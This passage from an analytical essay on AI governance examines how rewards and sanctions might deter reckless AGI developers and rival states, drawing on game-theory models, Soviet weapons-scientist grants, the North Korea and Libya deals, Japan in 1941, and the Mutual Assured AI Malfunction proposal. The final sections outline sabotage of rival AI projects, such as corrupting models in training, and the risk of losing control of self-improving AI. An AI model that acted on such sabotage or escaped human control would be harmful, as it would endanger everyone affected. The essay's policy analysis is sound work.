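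The clause also makes winning worth less to the companies that sign it, because the winner in the example gives up almost 10% of its profits. For the developer in the earlier example, lowering the value of success from 100 to 90 would lower the value of going ahead from 15 to 13.5 and the benefit needed to deter it from 10 to 8.5, but a reckless developer has no reason to sign.

Signatories also might not pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and clever accounting, and concede that the clause alone probably could not deal with a company that deliberately broke its word. OpenAI once had a different limit on private gains. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, Microsoft's share of future profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment. In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn their money into debt unless OpenAI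 became a more traditional business without such caps, and OpenAI made that change in October 2025. The nonprofit foundation now owns about a quarter of the shares, so it still has a claim on the profits for its public purpose, but the cap was removed before profits were large enough for it to apply.

In 2025, Bostrom proposed another way to spread the gains. Under his model, Open Global Investment, private companies would develop AGI within rules set by the government that hosts them. People and governments worldwide could buy shares in these companies, so a state that expected to lose the race could own part of the winning company.

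An owner who built a rival system might destroy the value of their shares, even though nobody would confiscate them. Suppose the developer in the first example holds shares in the leading company. The shares become worthless if the developer's project succeeds and displaces the leader, or if it fails and causes a catastrophe. If someone stops the project, the developer keeps the shares. They would then have to be worth 20 to deter the developer. If the authorities also confiscated shares from anyone caught running a dangerous project, shares worth 10 would be enough.

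A desperate developer cannot afford shares. Someone else could buy them on its behalf and pay it the dividends as long as it didn't start a rival project, but that would be a new scheme with its own conditions. A government with a large holding would lose money if regulators slowed the company down, so the shares that discourage it from starting a rival project might also discourage it from supporting safety rules.

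Critics also object that the model would enrich founders and early investors who had increased the danger. The objection is partly about fairness and partly about incentives, since future founders would see that people who had raced to build a dangerous technology became extremely rich. The host government could tax the largest gains heavily without abandoning the model, but rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation.

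### Benefits for states that accept limits

States have more to trade than companies do. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, uses the term "benefit sharing" for efforts to give more countries faster access to AI's economic and social benefits. The summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis divides the options into sharing resources, access and profits, which differ greatly as incentives.

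Resources such as chips may help the recipient do what the agreement forbids. If a gift of chips raised the chance of success in the first example from 0.3 to 0.5, going ahead would be worth 25 instead of 15, and the benefit needed to deter the developer would double from 10 to 20. The donor also could not easily take the chips back, whereas access to a model that runs on someone else's computers is easier to withdraw. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US government could offer other states money or monitored access to advanced private models to secure agreements it wants. A state that broke such an agreement could lose its access the same day.

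The proposal with the clearest conditions uses trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify states that comply with shared standards. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states. A government that sheltered a reckless project could therefore lose its certificate and, with it, its access to the market. The incentive to join would be strong if the United States and China both took part.

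A certificate would affect a desperate developer only through its government. The imaginary small team described earlier, sheltered by a hostile state, would receive nothing, but the state would have a reason to stop sheltering it. Deterring a company close to bankruptcy in a certified country would still require either firm enforcement or some benefit from its own government that it could lose.

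The incentive is also weakest for states that trade least. A country that other states already exclude loses little when they refuse to sell it AI products, so an offer would have to start by giving it something new. That benefit would have to be better than what the country could already buy. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes deliberate sharing from the passive spread of benefits through trade. If a state could buy nearly as good a model from a company outside the agreement, it would lose only the small difference in quality if its access were withdrawn.

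Donors need a reason to keep sharing, too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a suggestion by Dennis and others that sharing may appeal to leading states that want more of the world market. Their promise to share would then be easier to believe, because they would gain from keeping it. The same motive might also make them slower to cut off a valuable customer that broke the rules.

Some recent plans rely on other means. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China, and expects the signatories to put pressure on other states with some ability to develop frontier AI, because the risk falls on everyone. In Amodei's three-step plan, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Coordination might make China safer, but the plan does not include offering it chips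 in return for restraint. Relaxing the controls would be a valuable reward, but it would give a racing state the chips it most needs.

### A model of rewards and sanctions between rivals

Developers could also reward each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares such rewards with sanctions in a model of a two-player race. A Safe player pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1, while an Unsafe player pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, and players who finish together share it. A winner that has ignored safety throughout has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

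Suppose s is 1.5, p is 0.5, and the payoffs include only the prize, averaged over the length of the race. If two Safe players each receive 50, a player who switches to Unsafe wins the whole prize sooner and receives 75 on average, while the other gets nothing. If both switch, each receives 37.5. Each player is therefore tempted to switch, although both would be better off if neither did.

Players in the model then imitate whoever is doing well. When the prize is large, safety is better for the two players together if p is above 1 − 1/s, but imitation favours safety only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

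| Chance that an Unsafe winner loses everything | Better for the players together | What imitation favours | Effect of incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Rewards do no harm, but very efficient sanctions suppress useful risk taking |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Both can help, and sanctions usually help more |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Neither is needed |

Han and colleagues add players who always choose Safe and give up some of their own speed to influence the other player. Some slow down a rival that has chosen Unsafe, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. Others speed up a rival that has chosen Safe by sharing knowledge or staff.

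Sanctions can work even when they cost the punisher as much speed as they take from the offender. Rewards improve on ordinary safe play only if they add more speed than they cost. In one of the paper's examples, a reward costs the giver 1.5 units of speed and adds 3 to the receiver's. By the paper's formula for very large prizes, rewarders then hold their own against Unsafe players when p is above 0.44, instead of 0.78. At a risk of 0.75, rewards of this size left fewer Unsafe players in the population than sanctions of the same size.

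In this model, only sanctions cause over-regulation. When the risk is low, unsafe development is better for the players, but sanctions that do great harm to their target and little to the player imposing them drive it out anyway. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while a technology's danger is unknown, and that sanctions are stronger once the technology is known to be very dangerous.

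This conclusion does not transfer easily to catastrophic risk. A disaster in the model ruins only the player who caused it, so some unsafe races that are beneficial in the model would be terrible for everyone else. Another problem is that the reward is extra speed. In the example above, two players who reward each other each move at 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5, faster than an Unsafe player. If the aim is to slow AI development, money or market access would be a better reward.

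Rewards between rivals also tend to die out. A Safe player who accepts rewards without giving any does better than one who gives them, so players copy the first strategy and few rewarders remain, although those few help Safe players displace Unsafe ones. When there are both punishers and rewarders, the punishers do better. These results are a reason for a government to fund rewards instead of leaving them to competitors. Everyone in the model has the same stake, so the model cannot show how a developer with unusually little to lose would respond.

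### Paying people who look dangerous

If dangerous developers receive money for holding back, others have a reason to look dangerous. Critics have made the same objection to payments to weapons scientists and to North Korea.

Suppose a government offers 10 to every developer that seems ready to launch a reckless project. Only one is, but ten harmless companies could look equally threatening by spending 4 each on chips and a few alarming announcements. Each would gain 6, and the government would pay 110 instead of 10. The pretenders would then have the start of a real project, and one of them might later decide to finish it. If the reckless developer had kept its model, it could also come back the next year and ask for more.

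One answer is to offer the same benefit to every developer that meets the standard, whether or not anyone fears that developer, so that a company gains nothing by looking dangerous. Paying every such developer is expensive, and most of the money goes to those who would have behaved well anyway. General benefits are therefore most practical when each extra recipient adds little cost, as with permission to sell in a large market or access to a model that already exists.

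The government could also pay companies to register their chips, open their records and pass inspections, all of which it can verify. A company that announced a frightening project would then earn nothing by cancelling it. This would also make it harder for a developer to demand payment repeatedly, since one that kept a forbidden model would fail the next inspection. Some companies might buy chips just to collect the payment, so it would have to be smaller than the cost of the chips.

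Deciding in advance who will be paid, and how much, removes much of the remaining temptation to become a threat for the money. A scheme might cover only companies that owned a certain number of chips on a date before its announcement, and pay them a fixed sum that no threat could raise. But a cut-off date also excludes anyone who becomes desperate afterwards, when the incentive would be most useful. And if a newcomer could cause a catastrophe, people might not believe that the government would refuse to pay.

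None of these answers removes the problem, but punishing only the developers a government considers dangerous has a similar one, because some of them will try to look harmless and may be harder to find. A general benefit tied to inspections at least gives harmless developers a reason to show that they are harmless, which leaves inspectors with fewer developers to investigate.

### Developers whom no benefit would reach

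Some developers would not value anything a government could offer. A sect that expects the world to end next year has no use for a pension. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible is in the same position, unless they want something else more.

Payments could deter even researchers who expect to die soon. A researcher with six months left gains almost nothing from ten years of payments, but might value them if they went to their children. The payments would stop if the researcher took part in a forbidden project. This would fail only with people who have nobody they want to provide for.

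Developers who distrust every possible payer are also out of reach, at least at first. Small early payments might win some of them over, because each one lets the developer test the promise at little risk to either side. A developer in hiding is harder to win over. A published offer can reach it without anyone knowing its name, but accepting means coming forward, and it will not do that if it expects to be arrested.

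Benefits also fail against developers who expect an enormous prize. Suppose a founder believes that controlling a superintelligence would be worth 10,000, with a 0.5 chance of being stopped and a 0.3 chance of success if not stopped. Going ahead is worth 1,500, so if the founder's status quo is worth 5, a government would have to offer 1,495. If the government could cut the founder's chance of success to one in 1,000, it would not have to offer anything, because going ahead would be worth no more than the status quo.

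## Weapons scientists and isolated states that were offered a stake

Governments have already tried paying people not to misuse dangerous skills. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons lost their jobs or most of their pay. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a report of a lecture. Western governments feared that some of these people would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

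A few incidents made the fear plausible. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests* recounts that in October 1992 Russian security officials stopped more than 60 missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were about to leave for North Korea. Igor Domaradskij, a former director at a biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoirs that in March 1992 he was so desperate for work that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites his account and adds that nobody knows how many of his former colleagues moved to countries that might want biological weapons.

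### Grants for civilian research

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began funding projects in 1994, and a sister centre in Ukraine followed a year later. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit by GAO, which checks federal spending for the US Congress, describes how the scheme worked. Teams of scientists proposed civilian research, such as work on cancer drugs or reactor safety. Their government had to approve the proposal and certify that the senior members had worked on weapons. The donors then chose which projects to fund, and the centre paid the scientists tax-free, directly into their personal bank accounts.

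Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. Someone who spent four and a half months of the year on a project would have earned about $2,000, roughly twice the average worker's annual pay. Between 1994 and March 2001 the donors put $328.5 million into projects at the two centres, almost half of it from the United States.

The centres reached only some of the people who worried the donors. Officials estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists had worked in the Soviet Union. About 6,500 of them, or between 9% and 22%, took part in American-funded projects in 2000. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry had never submitted a proposal.

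The condition attached to the money was also weak, because a scientist who sold secrets would have lost the grant only if somebody found out. Three quarters of the senior scientists spent four and a half months or less on the projects in 2000, and the agreements did not let auditors check what they did with the rest of their time. A 1995 GAO report, summarised by the National Academies, had already noted that most recipients still worked at weapons institutes and might also be doing weapons research.

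### What scientists said they would do

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes about whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. About a fifth said they would. The share was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among the others. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

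The difference is large, but the survey cannot show that the grants caused it. Scientists who win Western grants probably speak better English and have more friends abroad, so they might have been less interested in working in North Korea even without a grant. It would be fairer to compare them with scientists who had applied for a Western grant and been refused, but those made up only 12% of the sample, or about 70 people. The 25% figure also combines them with scientists who had never applied.

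The survey also measured intentions, and fairly mild ones. *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise*, a 2004 White House review of the programme, describes the question as being about taking a job for a year. A scientist who would consider teaching physics in Damascus might not be willing to build a bomb there. The office that ran the American side of the programme had commissioned the survey, and the Russian atomic energy ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, where many of the nuclear weapons experts worked. But scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than the rest, so leaving some of them out may not have changed the result much.

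Russian grants did not make scientists less willing to work in these countries, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of the same research. If money alone kept people at home, Russian grants should have helped too, unless they were much smaller. Western grants may have worked by giving scientists colleagues and a reputation abroad that they did not want to lose. Those grants may also have gone to people who already preferred to work with the West.

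A different grant programme gives better evidence about cause and effect. In 1993 the financier George Soros paid $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. Anyone who applied and met some simple conditions, chiefly three publications in leading journals since 1988, received the money. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, could therefore compare scientists who had just enough publications with those who had just too few. The two groups should have been almost identical apart from the money. She found that the grant more than doubled the number of papers scientists near the cutoff later published and kept people in science, especially outside Moscow. It seems to have reduced emigration only in Moscow.

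The study shows that a small sum can change what poor scientists do with their careers. It does not show that grants stop the spread of weapons, because these scientists were basic researchers and those who left mostly went to countries such as the United States and Israel. Recipients had to say that they intended to spend most of the year on research, but Ganguli notes that this was hard to enforce. The decision rule implies that an unconditional gift does not affect a person's choice, but it does not account for de Courson and Nettle's desperation threshold. A scientist who can feed their family for a year has less need of a risky job abroad, even if nobody would take the money back.

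### How many actually went

In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets so far, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. He was the first executive director of the International Science and Technology Center, so he had an interest in its reputation. In *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, Alessi and Lehman (1998) credited the centre with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home.

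The grants cannot explain all of this restraint, because most of the scientists had no grant in any given year. Many could earn a living legally in other ways. In the survey, most respondents approved of restrictions on weapons researchers working abroad, and many put Russia's interests above their own. Police also stopped some who tried to leave, as they did at the airport in 1992.

A low rate of defection may still be too high if a weapons programme needs only a few experts. Applied to 30,000 scientists, the survey's figures imply that grants for everyone would reduce the number willing to consider a job in one of the four countries from 7,500 to 3,600. That would still leave far more candidates than a government seeking ten recruits would need. In *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?*, Albright, Brannan and colleagues discuss Vyacheslav Danilenko, a veteran of a Soviet nuclear weapons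 installation who worked in Iran from 1996 to 2002 and may have helped it develop detonators for a nuclear weapon. Danilenko denied this and told RFE/RL that he understood nothing about nuclear physics.

Scientists could also pass on knowledge without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe "brain drain through training", in which institutes in the former Soviet Union taught foreign students skills useful for weapons. In 1998 the Russian government closed one such course for Iranians in St Petersburg. A grant that kept a scientist at home would not have prevented such teaching, and the survey did not cover it.

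### Why the programme ended in Russia

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined a related programme at the US Department of Energy, which claimed to have supported 16,770 scientists and created 2,790 lasting jobs. The auditors had full payment records for about 6,450 people, and more than half of them had never claimed any experience with weapons. About 970 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. One institute was credited with 350 new jobs, but its officials knew of only 160, most of them part-time. Ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger staff, so the programme was helping to sustain the weapons institutes it was meant to draw experts away from. The department disagreed that the programme needed reassessing.

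In the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, the political scientist Sharon Weiner explains how an American programme to create civilian jobs for Russian weapons scientists came to fund short research projects instead. Jobs were hard to create in a country with little experience of markets. Officials found it easier to pay for projects and count the scientists who took part, which also looked better to Congress. The projects suited younger scientists, who expected to stay at the weapons institutes and had no need to sell their skills, but the programme had been set up because of the older experts, whose living standards had fallen furthest. The lack of new jobs also strengthened Russian suspicions that the Americans had come to spy.

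As Russia grew richer, its government lost interest. President Medvedev ordered the country's withdrawal from the ISTC in August 2010, and the centre closed its Moscow office and moved to Kazakhstan in 2015 (ISTC, *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement Establishing the International Science*). Schweitzer (2012) reports that donors had contributed more than $1 billion and that over 30,000 former weapons scientists had taken part. He had expected the centre to last ten years. He says Russia withdrew for political, security and financial reasons, but mainly because nobody in its government wanted to be responsible for the centre.

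Russia has since accused both centres of helping to develop biological weapons. The ISTC calls this patently false and points out that Russia itself approved the biological projects on its territory. On 7 January 2026 the Trump administration ordered the United States to withdraw from the Ukrainian centre and 65 other organisations, as Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026) reported.

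The programme was cheap, and it probably made some people less desperate when it mattered most. There is little evidence that it prevented particular sales of expertise, and better record-keeping would have helped only slightly. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, testimony to Congress with the same title as the 2001 audit, noted that it is hard to judge how aid affects what scientists want.

### The 1994 agreement with North Korea

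Western governments expected North Korea to be one of the countries that would hire these scientists, and the United States offered North Korea's government a stake too. North Korea had a small reactor that produced plutonium, was building two larger ones, and had threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It was poor and isolated, and had just lost its Soviet patron. After a crisis in which the United States considered bombing the reactor site, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994.

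| What they promised | What happened |
|---|---|
| North Korea would freeze its reactors and plutonium plant under inspection, and later dismantle them | The freeze held until December 2002, but dismantling never began |
| A US-led group would supply two reactors less suited to making weapons, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002, and the group abandoned the project in 2006 |
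| The United States would arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready | The oil came, often late, until late 2002 |
| Both would move towards normal political and economic relations | Washington eased some sanctions, but the two countries never exchanged ambassadors |

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another way to make material for a bomb, and said its diplomats had admitted it. North Korea denied that they had. The United States and its partners stopped shipping it oil. North Korea expelled the international inspectors, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, restarted its reactor and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

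American critics say that North Korea took the oil and cheated. North Korea says that the United States never meant to keep its side of the bargain, and points to the late reactors, the remaining sanctions and President Bush's January 2002 description of the country as part of an "axis of evil". Both complaints have some basis. North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a working enrichment plant in 2010, although how far enrichment work had progressed by 2002 is still disputed. The reactors were years behind schedule well before North Korea was accused of cheating.

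Distrust can make cheating sensible even for a government that would prefer the agreement to work. Suppose the agreement is worth 50 to a state if its partner delivers and 0 if it does not. A secret weapons programme costs 3 and is worth 20 as a fallback. If the partner would otherwise deliver, there is a 20% chance that it discovers the programme and cancels the agreement, leaving the state with only the fallback. The state then does better to cheat if it sees more than about a 35% chance that its partner will fail to deliver. If inspectors had a 50% chance of discovering the programme, that threshold would rise to about 51%. Inspection can therefore make up for some distrust, but a partner that delivers late gives the state a reason to cheat.

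The agreement kept North Korea from producing plutonium at the frozen site for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made enough for dozens of bombs a year. However, the freeze was easy to reverse because the deal let North Korea keep the reactor and its spent fuel until the last stages. Keeping them protected North Korea in case its partner proved unreliable, but it also let the country resume production within months.

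The American response to the enrichment work also raises Stigler's problem of marginal deterrence. Enrichment was probably years from producing a bomb, but the plutonium was almost ready to use. Stopping all the oil punished North Korea for the slower program by removing its main reward for holding back the faster one. A partial cut might have left North Korea with something to lose. The case against a partial cut is that a government that can cheat and still receive most of the oil has little reason to stop cheating, and other governments may learn to ask for payment in the same way.

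### Libya and the fate of those who comply

In December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with the United States and Britain. Inspectors arrived, and American aircraft and ships removed the nuclear equipment. In 2004 the Department of Energy extended to Libya its payments for weapons scientists, and the United States lifted most of its trade sanctions. It restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Up to that point both sides had largely done what they promised.

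In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces advanced on rebels in Benghazi, NATO countries began bombing his troops under a United Nations resolution to protect civilians. That month, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

A leader deciding whether to disarm cares about survival, so what happened to Gaddafi makes the offer look worse, whatever the reasons for his fall. Western governments could answer that they intervened because of how he treated his own people and had never promised to keep him in power. His nuclear programme was also so far from a bomb that it might not have protected him in 2011.

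Suppose disarming is worth 40 to such a leader, keeping the programme is worth 15, and being overthrown after disarming is worth −60. The leader should accept if the chance of a later overthrow is below 25%. If the other side raises its offer by half, to 60, the tolerable chance rises only to 37.5%, because an overthrown leader loses the reward. A larger offer is therefore a poor substitute for assurances of safety when leaders fear for their lives.

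Ukraine's experience supports the same conclusion. The Stimson Center credits American diplomacy and promises of assistance with persuading Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up the nuclear weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States also promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The money helped secure the weapons, but the next government to receive a similar offer will know that Russia broke its promise.

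### Governments that depend on trade

In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), the political scientist Etel Solingen compares nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and finds that governments which rely on exports and foreign investment to stay in power are less likely to seek nuclear weapons. A weapons programme would bring sanctions and frighten investors, which would hurt the government's supporters. Leaders who rely on nationalism and protected industries have much less to lose. On this view, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan held back partly because they had so much trade to lose, while North Korea had almost none. Libya gave up its programme when it wanted foreign investment in its oil industry.

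Other explanations fit several of these cases just as well. The United States protected Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan directly to stop their nuclear work. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a government that intends to build a bomb may avoid depending on trade, and sanctions isolate it further once others find out. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, seven years after it began opening its economy. Solingen describes a tendency, so one exception does not refute her, but it shows that fear of neighbours or a wish for prestige can outweigh a growing stake in trade.

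If Solingen is right, the United States could not have given North Korea a comparable stake with oil alone. The oil went to the state, whose leaders could lose it without losing their supporters. Trade would have given some North Koreans a reason to protect the agreement, but it would also have weakened the leaders' control, which may be why they never wanted much trade.

### What carries over to AI developers

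The grants to Soviet scientists worked partly because they were large compared with local wages. AI researchers at leading companies earn far more than any weapons scientist did. If 1,000 of them each wanted $1.5 million a year to stop, a year of payments would cost $1.5 billion, about as much as the ISTC says its donors spent during its whole time in Russia. Grants like those to Soviet scientists would appeal only to people such as the unpaid staff of a failing startup or engineers in a country under sanctions.

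It would also be harder to identify the right AI developers to pay. The weapons scientists had worked at a limited number of institutes and their governments could name them, but the donors never had a full list, and the Department of Energy's programme paid thousands of people who had never worked on weapons. Anyone with a computer can study AI, so impostors could easily qualify for payment.

Much of what weapons experts knew was secret or could be learned only through practice, so keeping an expert at home could keep some of that knowledge there too. AI researchers, by contrast, publish many of their methods, and some companies let anyone download their models. Paying a researcher to do safer work deprives a reckless project of their labour, but the project still has access to most of the knowledge it needs. This is less true of the most advanced systems, whose developers keep some of their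 methods secret.

A freeze on AI development would be easier to reverse than the freeze on North Korea's reactors. Inspectors could seal a reactor and check whether anyone had broken the seal, and the half-built reactors decayed while they stood idle. A trained model does not decay, and its owner can hide a copy on a few hard drives. A developer could take payments for years and then run the model the day the payments stopped, as long as it still had enough computers.

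The problem of assurance is much the same for AI developers. A company that gave up its most powerful model in return for government contracts would worry, as North Korea did, that the next government might not honour them. It might keep a copy as insurance, and an inspector who found the copy would have trouble telling whether the company had kept it out of fear or dishonesty.

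## States that expect to lose an AI race

North Korea bargained from poverty and isolation. A rich and powerful state can also act as if it had nothing to lose if it expects to lose what it has unless it acts. The value of holding back (S in the decision rule) depends on the future the state expects, which may be much worse than its present. Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 shows how this can happen.

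### Japan's decision for war in 1941

In early 1941 Japan ruled Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria, occupied much of eastern China and had the world's third-largest navy. It bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. In July, as Japan moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets, and American oil sales soon stopped. Britain and the Dutch East Indies imposed similar restrictions. Some historians think Roosevelt meant to let some sales continue and that officials turned the freeze into a full embargo.

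Japan's leaders knew their chances in a war were poor. On 31 July Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the oil would last two years, or 18 months if Japan went to war, and that he could not be sure of winning. In August young officials and officers at a government institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. Hideki Tojo, the army minister and soon to be prime minister, replied that wars do not go according to plan.

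Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 because they expected waiting to be worse. In September Nagano compared Japan to a patient who would slowly die without a dangerous operation. Bostrom uses a similar comparison in his argument about superintelligence. In November Tojo said he feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. They planned to seize South-East Asia's oil and defend a ring of islands, hoping that the Americans would tire of fighting and make peace.

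The table uses invented values to show how the embargo changed the choice for Japan's leaders. A successful war is worth 80 to them and a defeat is worth 0.

| Alternative to war | Value | Chance of success above which war looks better |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the empire and go on buying American oil | 60 | 0.75 |
| Leave China and buy oil again | 30 | 0.38 |
| Keep the empire without American oil | 10 | 0.13 |

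The embargo also created a deadline. Japan's oil stocks were shrinking, and its navy expected to fall from about 70% of the size of America's to about 30% by 1944. If a year's delay cut the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1, the value of going to war would fall from 16 to 8. A government with an alternative worth 10 would then gain from attacking now but not from attacking a year later.

Scholars disagree about whether Japan's decision to go to war with the United States in 1941 was rational. Scott Sagan argues in "The Origins of the Pacific War" (1988) that it was, because the leaders debated at length and chose between two outcomes they found repugnant. Eri Hotta, in *Japan 1941* (2013), blames them for drifting into a war they knew they would probably lose, because nobody would take responsibility for stopping it. Jeffrey Taliaferro argues in *Balancing Risks* (2004) that people take greater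 risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and that Japan's leaders saw withdrawal from China as a loss.

Much of the disagreement is about the middle row of the table. If leaving China was almost as bad as defeat, the gamble made sense. But Japan accepted far worse terms in 1945, and some ministers doubted the case for war before it began. At a conference on 1 November 1941, the finance minister, Okinori Kaya, asked whether the American fleet would attack if Japan waited. Nagano put the chances at 50–50, and Kaya said he did not think it would attack. A more accurate view of the future might therefore have deterred Japan more than a stronger American fleet would have.

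The case also qualifies Solingen's finding that governments that depend on trade are more cautious. Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that the effect depends on whether a government expects the trade to continue. Japan's dependence on American oil was a reason for restraint until the supply stopped, when it became a reason for war.

### How mutual sabotage is supposed to work

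A state that is losing an AI race could face a similar deadline, because its rival may become too strong to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this prospect will lead states to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, and that fear of sabotage will discourage such bids. It calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The clearest trigger for trying to stop a rival's AI project is what "Superintelligence Strategy" calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. The paper gives the example of a system that does excellent research at 100 times human speed and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if this only made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. If the state running the project lost control of it, every other state would be in danger. If the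 state kept control, it might gain weapons that could defeat even a nuclear power. Its rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they thought it was safe.

They could respond in increasingly serious ways:

1. spying on the developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
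4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Large data centres are hard to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction. A state that understood this would expect to pay for a data centre that rivals would disable before it was finished, so it should prefer to develop AI at a pace they could tolerate.

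MAIM combines denial and punishment. Denial, such as corrupting a model in training, lowers the project's chance of success. Punishment, such as an attack on unrelated targets, makes the state worse off than if it had never started the project.

### A prediction and a proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they propose ways to make it more stable. These include agreeing on the order of responses, building data centres far from cities, developing cyberattacks that would make missiles unnecessary, and letting rivals inspect large projects.

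Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assesses the two claims separately. He divides the prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as its rival:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
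- If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgements, but they show that a prediction can be doubtful even when each step is more likely than not.

The prediction and the proposal could each be right without the other. Even if the prediction is wrong, states might be safer if they did threaten each other's projects. Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown and an American victory in the race, and finds that the best policy depends on how one values each outcome. Someone who expects a slowdown to save humanity might want data centres to stay exposed to foreign spies and hackers, while someone who fears nuclear war more might want to strengthen the centres' defences and assure China that it has nothing to fear.

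### Whether a trailing state would strike

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would be certain enough of defeat to attack. AI may improve too gradually for any country to gain a large lead. China was only about six months behind when they wrote in 2025, and it could probably steal the leader's models. Countries might also be able to protect enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against a state with superintelligence.

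China's threat may not be credible even if China does expect to lose. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

These doubts reinforce each other. Suppose a trailing state values the present balance of power at 80, domination by its rival at 10 and a major war at 0. It thinks sabotage has a 50% chance of preserving the balance, a 20% chance of starting a war and a 30% chance of changing nothing. It should sabotage its rival if it thinks the chance of being dominated otherwise is above about 33%. If the chance of war is instead 40% and the chance of changing nothing is 10%, that threshold rises to about 51%, so a government that fears escalation needs to be surer that it is losing.

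A state that has almost given up hope is less cautious. If it sees a 0.9 chance of being dominated, waiting is worth only 17. It would then attack even with a 0.3 chance of success, a 0.5 chance of war and a 0.2 chance of no effect, because that attack is worth about 27. This is close to Japan's position in 1941. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because it has no other way to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that countries with weak AI programmes might choose preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their models. They see this as a danger that comes from the race itself and that MAIM could reduce.

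The newest work casts more doubt on whether a state would attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race could end in defeat by a rival, in war or in the loss of human control. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to guard against it. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think both might take that risk if they saw a rival's AI improving itself very rapidly.

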